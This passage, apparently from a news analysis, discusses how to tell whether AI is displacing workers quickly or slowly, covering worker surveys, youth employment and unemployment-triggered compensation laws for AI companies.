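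Surveys of workers would help show whether fear is spreading. If half of employed people came to think they might never work again, the politics of the slow path would start to resemble those of the fast one. Young people may come to believe this first. Berkowitz mentions an August 2026 poll in which more than a quarter of young adults said they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had.

The unemployment rate would be a poor guide to which path a country is on. Dean Baker, an economist quoted by Xinhua, points out that with almost no net immigration, growth of just 47,000 jobs a month is enough to keep US unemployment from rising. Employment among people aged 25 to 34 would show slow displacement much sooner.

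The choice of measure could soon matter for policy. Hall suggests laws that would require AI companies, once unemployment reached a set level, to share their profits and compensate people who lose their jobs. On the fast path, such a law could start payments before people badly needed the money. On the slow path, it might never take effect unless it also counted people who had stopped looking for work or had never been hired.
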